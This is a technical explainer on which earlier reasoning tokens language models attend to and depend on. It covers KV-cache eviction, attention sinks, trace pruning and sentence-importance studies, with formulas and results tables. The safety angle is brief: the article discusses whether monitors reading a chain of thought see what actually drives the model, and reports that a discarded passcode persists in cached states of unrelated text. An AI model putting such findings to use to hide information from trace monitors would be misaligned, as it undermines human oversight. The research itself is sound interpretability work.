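# What Pruning and Compression Experiments Show About Which Reasoning Tokens Language Models Reread

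## What does it mean for a model to reread its own reasoning?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts to write, including the question. The reasoning trace is all the text between the prompt and the final answer. Both the prompt and the trace consist of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) report that the models they measured averaged between about 6,000 and 16,000 tokens per problem on three sets of competition mathematics problems.

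Each new token can draw on every earlier one, but keeping them all available takes memory and time. Researchers have therefore tried to do without some of them by cutting words out of traces, training models to write less, or deleting stored data about old tokens. Most of this work aims to save memory and time, but it also provides evidence about which earlier tokens the later steps use.

People who monitor a model by reading its trace for errors or bad intentions need to know whether the sentences they read are the ones that drive what comes next. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that a trace works as stored state for the next computation, and that this role may differ from what the words mean to a human reader.

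### Attention and the KV cache

A language model writes one token at a time. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer contains several attention heads, which are the parts that bring in information from earlier positions. For every token a head computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the current token with the keys of all earlier tokens, and the better the match, the more of that token's value goes into the result. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Random Attention*, write this as

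$$o = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \mathrm{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $q$ is the current query, $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value of token $i$, $d$ is the length of these vectors and $o$ is the head's output. The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the attention weights $\alpha_i$ are all positive and add up to 1.

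*Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of working out ((42 + 84) × 4) − 5. A model might write "42 + 84 = 126", then "126 × 4 = 504", then "504 − 5 = 499". Muennighoff and colleagues say that once the model has written 126, it no longer needs "42 + 84" or the words around it, since only the result matters for the next operation. That is true of the arithmetic, but whether it is true of the network has to be tested, because an attention head computing 504 could take its information from "126", from "42" and "84", or from all three.

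In an invented example, one head gives a score of 3 to "126", 1 each to "42" and "84", and 0 to a stray "so". The softmax turns these into weights of about 0.76, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.04. If we remove "42" and "84", the weight on "126" rises to 0.95. So removing a token also changes how strongly the head reads the tokens that remain.

The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the trace grows, so the software stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them. Here, "rereading" means that a later token attends to the cached keys and values of an earlier one.

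In the first layer, the key and value cached for "126" come from that token and its position. The first layer's heads then mix in information from "42", "84" and everything else before it, and the second layer computes its keys and values from the mixture. By the upper layers, the cached state of "126" can hold a good deal of information about the preceding text.

The cache also gets large. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives its size in bytes, for one sequence, as

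$$2 \times L \times H \times d_h \times b \times T$$

with $L$ layers, $H$ key-value heads per layer, $d_h$ numbers in each key or value, $b$ bytes per number and $T$ tokens. The 2 is there because the cache holds both keys and values. Take 36 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 16-bit (2-byte) numbers. One token then costs 147,456 bytes, and 32,768 tokens cost 4.5 GiB. Qwen3-4B has these dimensions, and *KVSwap* (2025) puts its cache at 54 GiB for twelve sequences of that length, which is the same 4.5 GiB each. The model's own weights take up 7.5 GiB, so two long traces outweigh the model.

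Newer designs need less memory. According to *Minima-KV* (2026), only 16 of the 64 layers in Qwen3.6-27B attend to the full history, and the same 32,768 tokens need 2 GiB. The other 48 layers carry forward a state of fixed size, so rereading in the strict sense happens in only a quarter of the layers.

### Ways to take tokens away

The simplest experiment is to delete text from a finished trace, give the model what remains and ask for the answer. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) delete steps of roughly a sentence each, append a phrase such as "So the answer is", and sample five completions. They call the fraction of correct completions the "sufficiency" of the remaining text, which passes if at least four of the five are correct. They exclude problems the model can solve without a trace. They also remove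 steps that just state the answer, because otherwise a trace cut down to "the answer is 499" would pass.

The model processes the shortened text from scratch, so the remaining tokens carry nothing over from the deleted ones. If the model still answers correctly, the remaining words are enough to produce the answer, but it may have used the deleted words when it wrote the original. The model may also have recomputed what was deleted. In the running example, 42 and 84 are still in the prompt, so the model can add them again.

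Another approach is to train a model on shortened traces. *TokenSkip* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025) scores each token of a trace with a separate classifier, deletes the lowest-scoring tokens and fine-tunes the model on the rest, so that it learns to write shortened traces itself. If accuracy holds up, a model can reason without writing those tokens. But this is weak evidence about what the original model reread, because it may have relied on tokens that the retrained model has learned to do without.

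Eviction addresses this question most directly. As the model writes, the software periodically and permanently discards the cached states of some tokens. *Hold Onto That Thought* (Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues, 2025) uses eight benchmarks to compare several rules for choosing which states to discard. A budget caps the number of cached entries each attention head may hold, and many rules reserve part of it for the newest tokens, called a recency window. The model can't go back to the discarded states, but the surviving states were computed before the others were discarded.

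Sparse selection is milder than eviction because the whole cache stays in memory. The model reads only part of it for each new token, but a token it skips at one step is still available a thousand steps later. Sparse selection therefore tests whether the model needs a token at the current step, while eviction tests whether it will need that token at any later step.

Finally, researchers can forbid the model to write certain words. Wang and colleagues lower the scores of "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and similar words so far before each token is chosen that the model almost never picks them. This tests the effect of writing these words rather than rereading them. With "wait" banned, the model has no cached "wait" to attend to, but it may also skip the check that the word would have introduced, or introduce that check with different words. Any of these differences could change accuracy.

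### Why "attended to" and "load-bearing" come apart

A token is load-bearing if removing it lowers accuracy. Even before reasoning models existed, researchers doubted that attention weights could serve as a low-compute way to find such tokens. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes two 2019 studies. Jain and Wallace found that very different attention patterns could produce the same prediction. Serrano and Smith found that removing highly attended tokens often changed little, while removing tokens with low attention sometimes did great damage.

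Part of the reason is that the attention weights have to add up to 1, even when no token has information useful to the head. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) explains that the spare weight goes to the first token, whose value vector is close to zero, so the head adds almost nothing to the computation. Such a token is called an attention sink. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) finds that its value vector is 3 to 10 times smaller than a typical one in the same head.

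*Contribution Weights* (2026) finds that sinks actively suppress a head's output, and that the effect depends on both the direction and the size of the sink's small value vector. Deleting a sink may therefore be unsafe, because the model can need a token that gets a lot of attention but carries no information about the problem.

Attention also gives some indication of which reasoning tokens matter. In *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026) repeatedly delete the token whose removal least reduces the probability of the remaining trace and answer. They find that attention scores can predict the order in which tokens are deleted.

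Copies cause a different problem, because they can make a necessary token look unimportant. In the running example, "126" occurs twice, once as a result and once at the start of the next line, and a model that loses one can read the other. The cache also holds copies, since every key-value head stores its own version of every token. In *Random Attention*, Wang and colleagues planted a made-up fact such as "Let zq = 4729" in real traces and asked for the value 1,536 tokens later. They controlled which of the eight key-value heads in each layer of Qwen3-4B still held the fact. The model produced the value in 3% of trials with only the best single head and 1% with only the next-best, but in 60% with both, 83% with three heads and 99% with all eight. Someone who evicted the fact from five heads, and happened to spare the right three, would see fairly little damage and might decide that the fact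 was unimportant, even though the model could not answer the question without it.

The hardest complication is that later states already contain information from earlier tokens. Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, shows this with prompts instead of reasoning traces. A prompt contains a rule (cancel an order only if its status is pending) and a field giving the status. Li uses activation patching, which overwrites a model's internal states at chosen positions with states saved from another run. When Li replaced only the cached state of the status field, Llama-3.1-8B still followed the old status. On a scale where 0 means no change in the decision and 1 means a full switch, the patch scored −0.028. Recomputing everything after the field scored 1.0. The model had already computed the consequence of the status while processing the prompt and stored it mostly at later punctuation marks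 and line breaks. Li puts the field's own contribution at under 1%, although the score of 0.137 for Mistral-7B doesn't fit that estimate.

When Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning before deciding, patching the field alone was enough, with a score of 1.00 compared with 0.00 without the reasoning. At least in this setting, a model that reasons in writing goes back to the source.

Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MEMENTO*, find the same kind of carry-over inside traces. They trained models to write a short summary after each block of reasoning. The software then discards the block and keeps the summary. In one comparison, they kept the summaries' text but recomputed their cached states without the blocks in view. A Qwen3-8B model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest fell from 66.1% to 50.8%. Some of that drop may come from a mismatch with training, which used the original states.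 A second experiment avoids this problem. The team hid a random five-digit passcode in a block and trained a small classifier to recover the digits from the cached states of the following summary, whose text had nothing to do with the passcode. The classifier got 60–70% of the digits right, compared with 10% for guessing. It still got 26.7% right from the next summary, which was written after the block had been discarded.

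So evicting a passage from the cache doesn't remove all of its influence. *KVEraser* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which aims to erase misleading passages from a context, reports that deleting a passage's cache entries and reusing the rest can fail completely, because the later states still reflect the passage. Experiments that only block attention to a passage have the same limit, and for this reason *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes its own version of the method as an approximation.

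In the sum, a correct 499 after evicting "42 + 84" therefore has two possible explanations. The model may have needed only the number 126, or it may have needed information about how 126 was computed and found it in the cached state of "126". Deleting the text and recomputing the cache removes that information from the cached state, so the two kinds of experiment can give different results for the same tokens.

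### Benchmarks and a common unit

Four sets of test problems recur in this research:

- GSM8K: grade-school arithmetic word problems.
- MATH-500: 500 competition-level problems in algebra, geometry, number theory and related fields.
- AIME: the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard high-school contest with 30 problems a year.
- GPQA-Diamond: 198 multiple-choice science questions at graduate level.

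A single AIME problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so small differences in AIME scores mean little. In *Random Attention*, scores on sets of 60 contest problems had a standard deviation of about 4 points between runs.

Trace length varies even more than difficulty across these experiments. The Llama model in *TokenSkip* used an average of 213 tokens on a GSM8K problem, while the reasoning models in the word-banning experiments used around 15,000 on an AIME 2025 problem when no words were banned. Dropping half the tokens is therefore a very different intervention in the two cases.

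Authors also report compression in incompatible ways. The common unit here is the share kept, the fraction of tokens or cache entries that remain.

| Reported as | Share kept |
| --- | --- |
| "Keep fraction" of 0.5 (Singh and Hakkani-Tür) | 50% |
| "Compression ratio" of 0.5 (Xia and colleagues) | 50% intended; 53% in practice on GSM8K, 58% on MATH-500 |
| "4× compression" (Wang and colleagues, *Random Attention*) | 25% |
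| Budget of 512 entries (Liu and colleagues) | 512 divided by the length so far, e.g. 12.8% at 4,000 tokens |

With a fixed budget, the share of the history kept shrinks as the model writes. A budget of 1,024 entries holds everything at first, but only a quarter of the history at 4,096 tokens and a sixteenth at 16,384.

Evicting a share of the cache is also less severe than deleting the same share of the text. Deleting three quarters of the words leaves a quarter of them. But if eight key-value heads each independently keep a random quarter of their entries, the chance that a single draw removes a given token from all eight is 0.75 to the eighth power, or about 10%. The other 90% of tokens remain in at least one head, though repeated evictions lower that figure for older tokens.

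## Which earlier tokens do later steps attend to?

### The average profile

Averaged over all layers and heads, attention during reasoning goes mostly to the beginning and end of the text. Muennighoff and colleagues measured this on one trace that Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, wrote for an AIME 2025 problem. Much of the weight falls on the first four tokens. The rest of the prompt and the marker that opens the trace also get more weight than the later reasoning. Within the trace, the weight keeps falling, then rises sharply near the end and is highest there at the token just before the one being generated.

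One smoothed curve from one trace is weak evidence, but *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) reports a similar pattern in search agents, models that alternate between reasoning and reading search results. At the start of a new reasoning step, the latest search results get about 10% of the attention, results from one turn earlier get 1.7%, and older ones stay near 0.7%. The agents' own earlier reasoning gets most of the attention, although the search results take up far more of the text.

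The peak at the start arises because the first tokens act as attention sinks, which draw attention largely regardless of what they mean. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) measured attention on 256 texts of 4,096 tokens each and found that, in all but the two bottom layers, the last token often gave more than half of its attention to the first. According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), the first token's key vector is unusually short but points in nearly the same direction as the queries, so the token still gets a high attention score. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that sinks are useful because they keep a model from over-mixing, or blending the information of many tokens together at every layer.

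A short calculation shows why removing a sink does damage. Suppose we remove a set of tokens that together hold a share $A$ of a head's attention, and let $\bar v$ be the weighted average of their value vectors. Once the softmax has rescaled the remaining weights, the head's output changes from $o$ to $o'$ by

$$o' - o = \frac{A}{1-A}\,(o - \bar v).$$

If a sink has half the attention weight and a value vector close to zero, the right-hand side is about $o$, so the output roughly doubles. Later layers then receive a signal that is too large, even though no information about the problem has been lost.

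By the same formula, removing many tokens from the middle of the profile can change the output even if each gets little attention. If 5,000 tokens get 0.00006 each, they hold 30% of the attention, and removing them all moves the output by 0.43 times the distance between $o$ and $\bar v$. Whether this change matters depends on the value vectors, which an attention profile doesn't include.

### What individual heads do

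An average over all heads can also hide what a minority of them do. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Long-Decoding Inference with Reasoning-Aware Attention Sparsity*, inspected attention maps by hand for the 784 heads of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 100 MATH-500 problems. An attention map is a grid with one row for each new token and one column for each earlier one. More than 70% of the maps were "lazy", their term for maps with weight only on the first and most recent tokens.

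Another 20–25% of the maps contained "milestone tokens". These get a lot of attention soon after the model writes them, then less and less, and the attention never recovers. On the map, each one is a bright column that fades towards the bottom, which Hu and colleagues call a waterfall pattern. The remaining 1–2% contained "phoenix tokens", which go unused for more than 128 steps and then get attention again. Almost all of these were in the prompt.

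The attention curve averaged across heads mostly reflects the lazy heads. If a fifth of the heads give a milestone a weight of 0.2 and the rest give it none, its average weight is 0.04. Milestones also peak at different places and times, so smoothing flattens their peaks further.

Hu and colleagues compare milestones to lemmas in a proof. In their example, the model converts the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates. Attention first goes to tokens in the early steps, such as the calculation of $r = 3$. It then moves to tokens that combine the results into $(3, \pi/2)$, and the final answer attends only to those. This fits the idea that a conclusion replaces the steps that led to it. But the combined result comes right before the final answer, so a head that attends mostly to recent text would produce much the same attention pattern.

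Hu and colleagues built an eviction method, RaaS, on this pattern. Whenever a token's attention weight exceeds a threshold, RaaS stamps the token with the current step, and when the cache is full it evicts the token with the oldest stamp. It never evicts prompt tokens, because phoenix tokens usually occur in the prompt. They set the threshold at about 0.0001 so that roughly half of the tokens get a new stamp at each step.

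### How often attention comes back

If milestones fade for good, a model can drop them once their weight is low. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LazyEviction*, argue that this is often a mistake, because most tokens regain attention later. They track a quantity called the maximum recurrence interval (MRI), the longest gap between two moments at which a token was important. Let $\mathrm{TS}_t$ be the latest step, up to step $t$, at which the token's attention weight reached a threshold $\alpha$. Then

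$$\mathrm{MRI}_t = \max\{\mathrm{MRI}_{t-1},\ \mathrm{TS}_t - \mathrm{TS}_{t-1}\}.$$

Suppose the model writes a token at step 100, and the token's attention weight reaches the threshold at steps 101, 102, 110 and 260. The gaps are 1, 1, 8 and 150, so the MRI is 150.

On GSM8K and MATH-500, over 90% of tokens had an MRI above 1. For a Qwen model whose MATH-500 outputs were up to 8,000 tokens long, 80% of tokens had an MRI below 175. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that recurrence is nearly universal, but that a fairly short observation window will capture most of it.

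The first of these figures is not very informative, because a token has an MRI above 1 if it reaches the threshold, misses it for a single step and reaches it again. With a threshold that marks about half of the tokens at each step, random fluctuation would be enough to produce this. If a coin flip decided at each step whether a token was marked, practically all tokens would have an MRI above 1 after a few dozen steps.

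The threshold is also very low. In a text of 8,000 tokens, a head that gave every token the same weight would give each one 1/8,000, or 0.000125. The threshold for the Qwen model is 0.0001, so a token can count as important while getting less than an equal share. The gap is wider in shorter texts. The Qwen model's prompts and outputs on MATH-500 averaged 2,984 tokens together, so an equal share was more than three times the threshold. For the Llama model on GSM8K, the average was 344 tokens, and an equal share was nearly six times the higher threshold of 0.0005 used there.

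The long intervals are better evidence. In 2,000 coin flips, the longest gap between two heads would be roughly a dozen flips. A fifth of the tokens in the Qwen traces had gaps of 175 steps or more, so attention to them stays low for long stretches and then rises again. The threshold makes it unclear how high it rises.

This also makes the disagreement with Hu and colleagues smaller than it looks. Hu and colleagues counted attention maps in which a token visibly returned after 128 steps, while Zhang, Zhang and colleagues counted tokens whose attention crossed a low threshold. A token whose attention rises from 0.00005 to 0.00015 would count as recurring by the second measure, but nobody would notice the change on a map.

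LazyEviction turns the intervals into a score that predicts whether a token will be needed again:

$$I_t = \exp\!\left(-\frac{t - \mathrm{TS}_t}{\mathrm{MRI}_t}\right) + \frac{1}{\mathrm{MRI}_t}.$$

For example, two tokens may both have last reached the threshold 30 steps ago. One has an MRI of 150 and scores 0.83, because a gap of 30 steps is normal for it. The other has an MRI of 5 and scores 0.20, because it would usually have reached the threshold again by now. The software evicts the token with the MRI of 5 first.

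Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compared this rule with RaaS and two older ones. H2O keeps the tokens that have received the most attention in total so far, plus the recent ones, and TOVA keeps those that receive the most attention at the current step. They tested two smaller models, one Llama and one Qwen, that DeepSeek had trained on traces from its reasoning model R1. They kept 50% of the tokens for the Llama model and report a "compression ratio" of 65% for the Qwen model, which appears to be the share kept as well. They set both token budgets from the average length of the full text, so longer traces kept a smaller share of their tokens.

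| Accuracy (%) | Llama-8B, GSM8K | Llama-8B, MATH-500 | Qwen-7B, GSM8K | Qwen-7B, MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full cache | 74.7 | 62.0 | 91.7 | 86.4 |
| H2O | 62.2 | 56.0 | 89.4 | 81.2 |
| TOVA | 66.3 | 56.2 | 80.1 | 79.0 |
| RaaS | 39.9 | 58.2 | 86.4 | 83.0 |
| LazyEviction | 72.7 | 60.4 | 90.1 | 84.6 |

LazyEviction leads in all four columns, but recurrence doesn't explain the whole lead. RaaS, for example, collapses on GSM8K mostly because it has too little room for the trace. Its budget is 172 entries, half of 344 tokens. RaaS never evicts the prompt, which averages 86 tokens, so 86 entries are left for a trace of about 258 tokens.

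LazyEviction also evicts only once every few dozen steps, so between evictions it holds more entries than its budget allows. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues gave H2O the same delay, at a budget of 192 entries on GSM8K, its accuracy rose from 66.3% to 70.0%, about half the way to LazyEviction's 73.6%. The rest of the gap suggests that the timing of past attention helps to predict future attention. When they dropped the exponential term from LazyEviction's score, its accuracy fell to 69.7%. A hundredfold change in the threshold $\alpha$ moved the Qwen model's accuracy by only 0.3 points. The comparison doesn't include a random baseline.

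### Looking back from the final answer

An eviction rule has to guess what the model will read later. Once a trace is finished, researchers can simply measure it. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Thinking-Token Selection for Efficient Reasoning in Large Reasoning Models*, ran completed texts through the same two distilled models and gave each trace token $t_j$ the score

$$I_{t_j} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \alpha_{a_i,\,t_j},$$

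the attention it receives from all $K$ tokens of the final answer, aggregated over layers and heads. In a trace of more than 12,000 tokens, only 21.1% of the tokens scored above the mean. The prompt tokens, by contrast, had high scores throughout.

The 21.1% shows that the scores are skewed. Guo and colleagues also take it as a sign that few tokens matter, but the mean is an arbitrary cutoff. In an exponential distribution, 37% of values lie above the mean, and that alone doesn't make the other 63% negligible.

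Their next experiment is more convincing. They asked the model to answer from only the question and a fraction of the trace tokens. Keeping the top 30% by score brought accuracy almost back to the level of the full trace, and did much better than keeping the same number of random or bottom-ranked tokens. So attention from the answer does pick out useful text, but that text may include the answer itself. Guo and colleagues don't describe removing steps that state the result, as Nikankin and colleagues did before running their deletions.

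They also sorted the tokens into ten groups by score and found more content words in the higher groups. They counted nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs as content words and everything else as function words. In a mathematical trace, this puts numerals and operators in the same class as "the" and "of", so the result doesn't show whether the answer attends to numbers.

*From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured attention in three distilled R1 models on 100 MATH-500 problems each. Answer tokens attended most to the rest of the answer, then to the trace, and relatively little to the question. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding about the prompt, because the paper added up the attention to each segment, and questions are short. If an answer gave 5% of its attention to a question of 100 tokens and 30% to a trace of 6,000, the trace would get six times as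 much in total, but the average question token would get ten times as much as the average trace token.

Trace length similarly distorts rankings of attention heads. Zhang, Lin and colleagues looked for the heads with the most attention from answer to trace. Some of these were in the earliest layers and spread their attention almost evenly over punctuation and prepositions. They scored high because the trace is long. The other top heads were mostly in the middle layers. In the examples plotted from these heads, attention moves forward through the trace as the model writes the answer, often stopping near a "wait" or "alternatively", where one attempt at a solution ends. Sometimes it follows several parallel tracks, which seem to correspond to alternative solutions or checks. The model seems to be rereading its working as it writes the answer.

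Nie, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ATTNPO*, measured how well individual attention heads separate essential reasoning steps from redundant ones. They asked three language models to label the steps of traces for 300 fairly easy questions as essential or redundant, and kept the labels on which all three agreed. For each head, they computed how often an essential step gets more attention per token from the final answer than a redundant step in the same trace. Guessing would give 50%. The best head reached 95% in the 1.5B model and 96% in the 7B model, but most heads were at or below 50%. Combining a few of the best heads raised the score slightly, and adding more soon stopped helping or lowered it.

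The labels are a weak point. Nikankin and colleagues asked one of the same models, Gemini-2.5-Pro, to predict which steps could be removed without losing the correct answer, and it was right at most 60% of the time. Nie and colleagues also ran a test that needs no new labels. They used the best head to score the steps in correct AIME 2024 traces, then deleted 30% of the steps. Deleting the highest-scoring steps reduced the chance of at least one correct answer in 32 attempts, while deleting the lowest-scoring steps had little effect.

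Guo and colleagues got useful scores from all heads together even though most heads are no better than chance. This is possibly because a head with nearly flat attention adds about the same amount to every token, so the few selective heads still determine the ranking.

Repeated steps, which are common in reasoning traces, also make attention scores harder to interpret. *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026) finds that when a step occurs more than once, attention tends to concentrate on the later occurrence. If a model computes 126, checks it and gets 126 again, attention from the answer will make the first calculation look unimportant, even though the solution depended on it at the time. The paper also warns that a trace's scores vary with its length and structure.

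### Planning sentences and calculation sentences

Later reasoning steps, like the final answer, attend to earlier parts of the trace. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied which sentences influence later reasoning, and compared attention with two causal measures. They used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and ten MATH problems that it solves 25–75% of the time, with one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight categories. About a third were calculations ("active computation"), 15.5% were planning, and 14% were "uncertainty management", which includes backtracking sentences such as "Wait, I made a mistake".

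The first causal measure is resampling. For each sentence $S_i$, Bogdan and colleagues let the model continue 100 times with the sentence in place. They also restarted it 100 times from just before the sentence, so that it wrote a replacement $T_i$ and carried on from there. They discarded replacements that meant nearly the same as the original and compared the final answers:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\ \|\ p(A)\,\big].$$

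Here $A$ is the final answer with the original sentence, and $A'$ is the final answer when that sentence is replaced. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when $A$ and $A'$ have the same distribution and grows as their distributions differ more. Planning and backtracking sentences scored higher than calculations and recalled facts.

One of their problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five digits of four bits each make 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three bits. Its chance of reaching the correct answer declines until sentence 13, then jumps when the model proposes converting the number to decimal instead. That sentence contains no calculation, but it starts the one that leads to the correct answer, 19.

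Resampling measures how much depends on which sentence the model writes, not how much later steps use that sentence. Once the model has decided to convert to decimal, it computes 419,430 on nearly every attempt. Resampling therefore produces few different replacements for that sentence, which makes the estimate for it noisy, even though later steps need the number. When Bogdan and colleagues instead interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately, calculations shifted the answers more than any other category of sentence.

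Bogdan and colleagues measured attention between two sentences by averaging each head's weights over all pairs of tokens in them. For each head, they then scored every sentence by the average attention it receives from sentences at least four places later. In some heads, a few sentences score far above the rest. Bogdan and colleagues found these heads by their kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a distribution has extreme outliers, and called them receiver heads. Heads' kurtosis on one half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with their kurtosis on the other half, so being a receiver head is a fairly stable property. The 16 strongest receiver heads also tended to favor the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60. The average for randomly chosen heads was 0.45, which suggests that much of this agreement isn't special to receiver heads.

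Planning, backtracking and self-checking sentences got the most attention from receiver heads, and calculations got very little. The order was the same in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but the differences were smaller. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) later applied the method to R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and again found many planning and self-reflective sentences among those that got the most attention.

To see whether receiver heads matter for accuracy, Bogdan and colleagues switched heads off on 32 MATH problems, where the intact model scored 64.1%. Switching off 128 of the model's 1,920 heads caused no significant drop. Accuracy fell to 27.7% with 512 receiver heads off, compared with 37.3% with the same number of control heads off in the same layers. This difference is statistically significant, but it appeared only after they disabled more than a quarter of the model's heads. Switching off a head also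 removes everything else it does, so the result doesn't show that losing its attention to planning sentences caused the drop in accuracy.

The second causal measure, attention suppression, comes closest to testing rereading. Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and measured how much the predictions for each later token changed. Because the block applies to all later tokens, their states can't get the sentence's content directly. But the later text is unchanged and may repeat that content.

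All three measures agree with each other, but only weakly:

| Measures compared | Mean rank correlation | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Receiver-head attention and resampling | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Attention suppression and resampling | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Receiver-head attention and attention suppression | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |

Receiver-head attention and resampling correlated positively in 18 of the 20 traces, but receiver-head attention is a poor guide to the influence of individual sentences. If the scores were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.22 would mean that, of two random sentences, the one with more receiver-head attention is also the more influential one about 57% of the time. Bogdan and colleagues consider the correlation between suppression and resampling substantial, because the two measures capture partly different things and resampling is noisy. Noise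 lowers correlations, so the true relationships may be stronger. The correlation between suppression and resampling is also higher, at 0.34, for sentences fewer than five places apart.

"Thought Anchors" gives two cautions about its results. First, a sentence's position affects its receiver-head score. A late sentence competes with more earlier ones for the same total attention, which lowers its score, but it is also closer on average to the sentences that follow it, which raises its score. There is no reason to expect these effects to cancel. Exploratory checks gave no sign that they overturn the findings, and the only correction was to leave out the nearest sentences. Second, blocking a sentence gives the model input unlike anything in its training, so some of the measured effect may be a reaction to the strange input rather than to the loss of the sentence.

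Two differences in measurement can explain why calculations score low even though the milestone tokens of Hu and colleagues include intermediate results. Bogdan and colleagues average over whole sentences, so if "126" gets a weight of 0.1 and the other 19 tokens in its sentence get nothing, the sentence scores 0.005. They also leave out the nearest sentences, while a milestone gets most of its attention soon after the model writes it. A result that gets heavy attention from the next two sentences and none from later ones would be a clear milestone with a very low receiver-head score.

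Nikankin and colleagues found that in five models, a reasoning step's importance correlates only weakly with its category, length or position. They judged importance by whether the model can still answer correctly without the step. A plan can guide the reasoning when the model writes it and still be removable afterwards, because the calculations it led to are already in the trace.

### What an attention map can establish

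A low weight is easier to interpret than a high one. By the formula for removed tokens, removing one token with a weight of 0.0001 moves a head's output by about a ten-thousandth of the distance between that output and the token's value vector. If the weight is that low in every head, the current step hardly reads the token. But this holds only for one token at one step. Removing thousands of such tokens together could have a larger effect, and the model may still need the token 500 steps later.

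A high attention weight may belong to a sink or to one of several copies of the same number, so researchers have to intervene to show that the model uses a token. Zhang, Lin and colleagues did this with activation patching in a controlled setting and found that changing the internal states of key reasoning tokens could flip the answer. *ThoughtFold* (2026) ranks steps for pruning by the attention they get from the answer, using that attention as a practical proxy without assuming that it explains every dependency.

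Even when an intervention confirms the link, the attention map shows only which position a later token reads from, not what information is stored there. In the passcode experiment by Kontonis and colleagues, if a later token had used the hidden digits, its map would have shown it attending to a summary about something else.

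## How much of the text of a trace can be deleted before accuracy falls?

Researchers who delete text from traces have made two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a model can learn to write shorter traces without losing accuracy. Training on shortened traces tests this. The second is that a finished trace contains text the model doesn't need to reach its answer. Deleting text from the trace tests this.

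### TokenSkip

TokenSkip, the method of Xia and colleagues, tests the first claim. The model writes traces for a set of training problems, and Xia and colleagues throw out those that end in a wrong answer. They then score every token with LLMLingua-2, a small classifier that other researchers developed to shorten prompts. It learned from text in which GPT-4 had marked the important words. For each token $c_i$ it returns the probability $I(c_i)$ that the token is important. For each trace, Xia and colleagues pick a share $\gamma$ at random from 50%, 60% and so on up to 100%, and keep

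$$\tilde{c} = \{c_i : I(c_i) \ge I_\gamma\},$$

where the threshold $I_\gamma$ leaves a share $\gamma$ of the tokens. They fine-tune the model on the question, the value of $\gamma$, the shortened trace and the unchanged answer. At run time the user puts the desired $\gamma$ after the question, and the model writes a trace of roughly that length.

One example problem asks for Leo's age. Marcus is half as old as Leo and five years younger than Deanna, who is 26. The full trace has four numbered steps: Deanna is 26, Marcus is 26 − 5 = 21, Leo is twice as old as Marcus, and 2 × 21 = 42. After pruning, the second step's calculation reads "26 - 5 21" and the last step reads "Marcus 21, Leo's age 2 x 21 = 42". Pruning removed the step numbers, the words "is", "so" and "since", and the first equals sign. It kept all the other numbers, including the answer.

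Xia and colleagues also gave the pruned text to Llama-3.1-8B and asked it to reconstruct the original. The model wrote a complete solution, with equations such as M = D − 5 that the original didn't contain. This is weak evidence that the pruned text preserves the reasoning, because the prompt included the question and the model may have solved the problem without using the pruned text.

The main results are for Llama-3.1-8B. As a control, Xia and colleagues limited the length of the original model's output, which they call truncation.

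| Nominal share kept | TokenSkip, GSM8K (%) | Truncation, GSM8K (%) | TokenSkip, MATH-500 (%) | Truncation, MATH-500 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 86.2 | 86.2 | 48.6 | 48.6 |
| 90% | 86.1 | 70.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| 80% | 84.3 | – | 47.3 | – |
| 70% | 82.5 | 25.9 | 46.7 | 45.0 |
| 60% | 81.1 | – | 42.0 | – |
| 50% | 78.2 | 7.0 | 40.2 | 27.4 |

(The original table prints the first truncation loss on GSM8K as 26.0 points, but 86.2 to 70.2 is 16.0.)

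When set to cut traces by half, TokenSkip and truncation use about the same number of tokens on GSM8K (113 and 104), but TokenSkip's accuracy is 71 points higher. Truncation is an easy control to beat because it cuts off the end of the text, so a long trace never reaches an answer. The comparison doesn't show whether LLMLingua-2 picks better tokens than random selection would, and Xia and colleagues did not include a random baseline.

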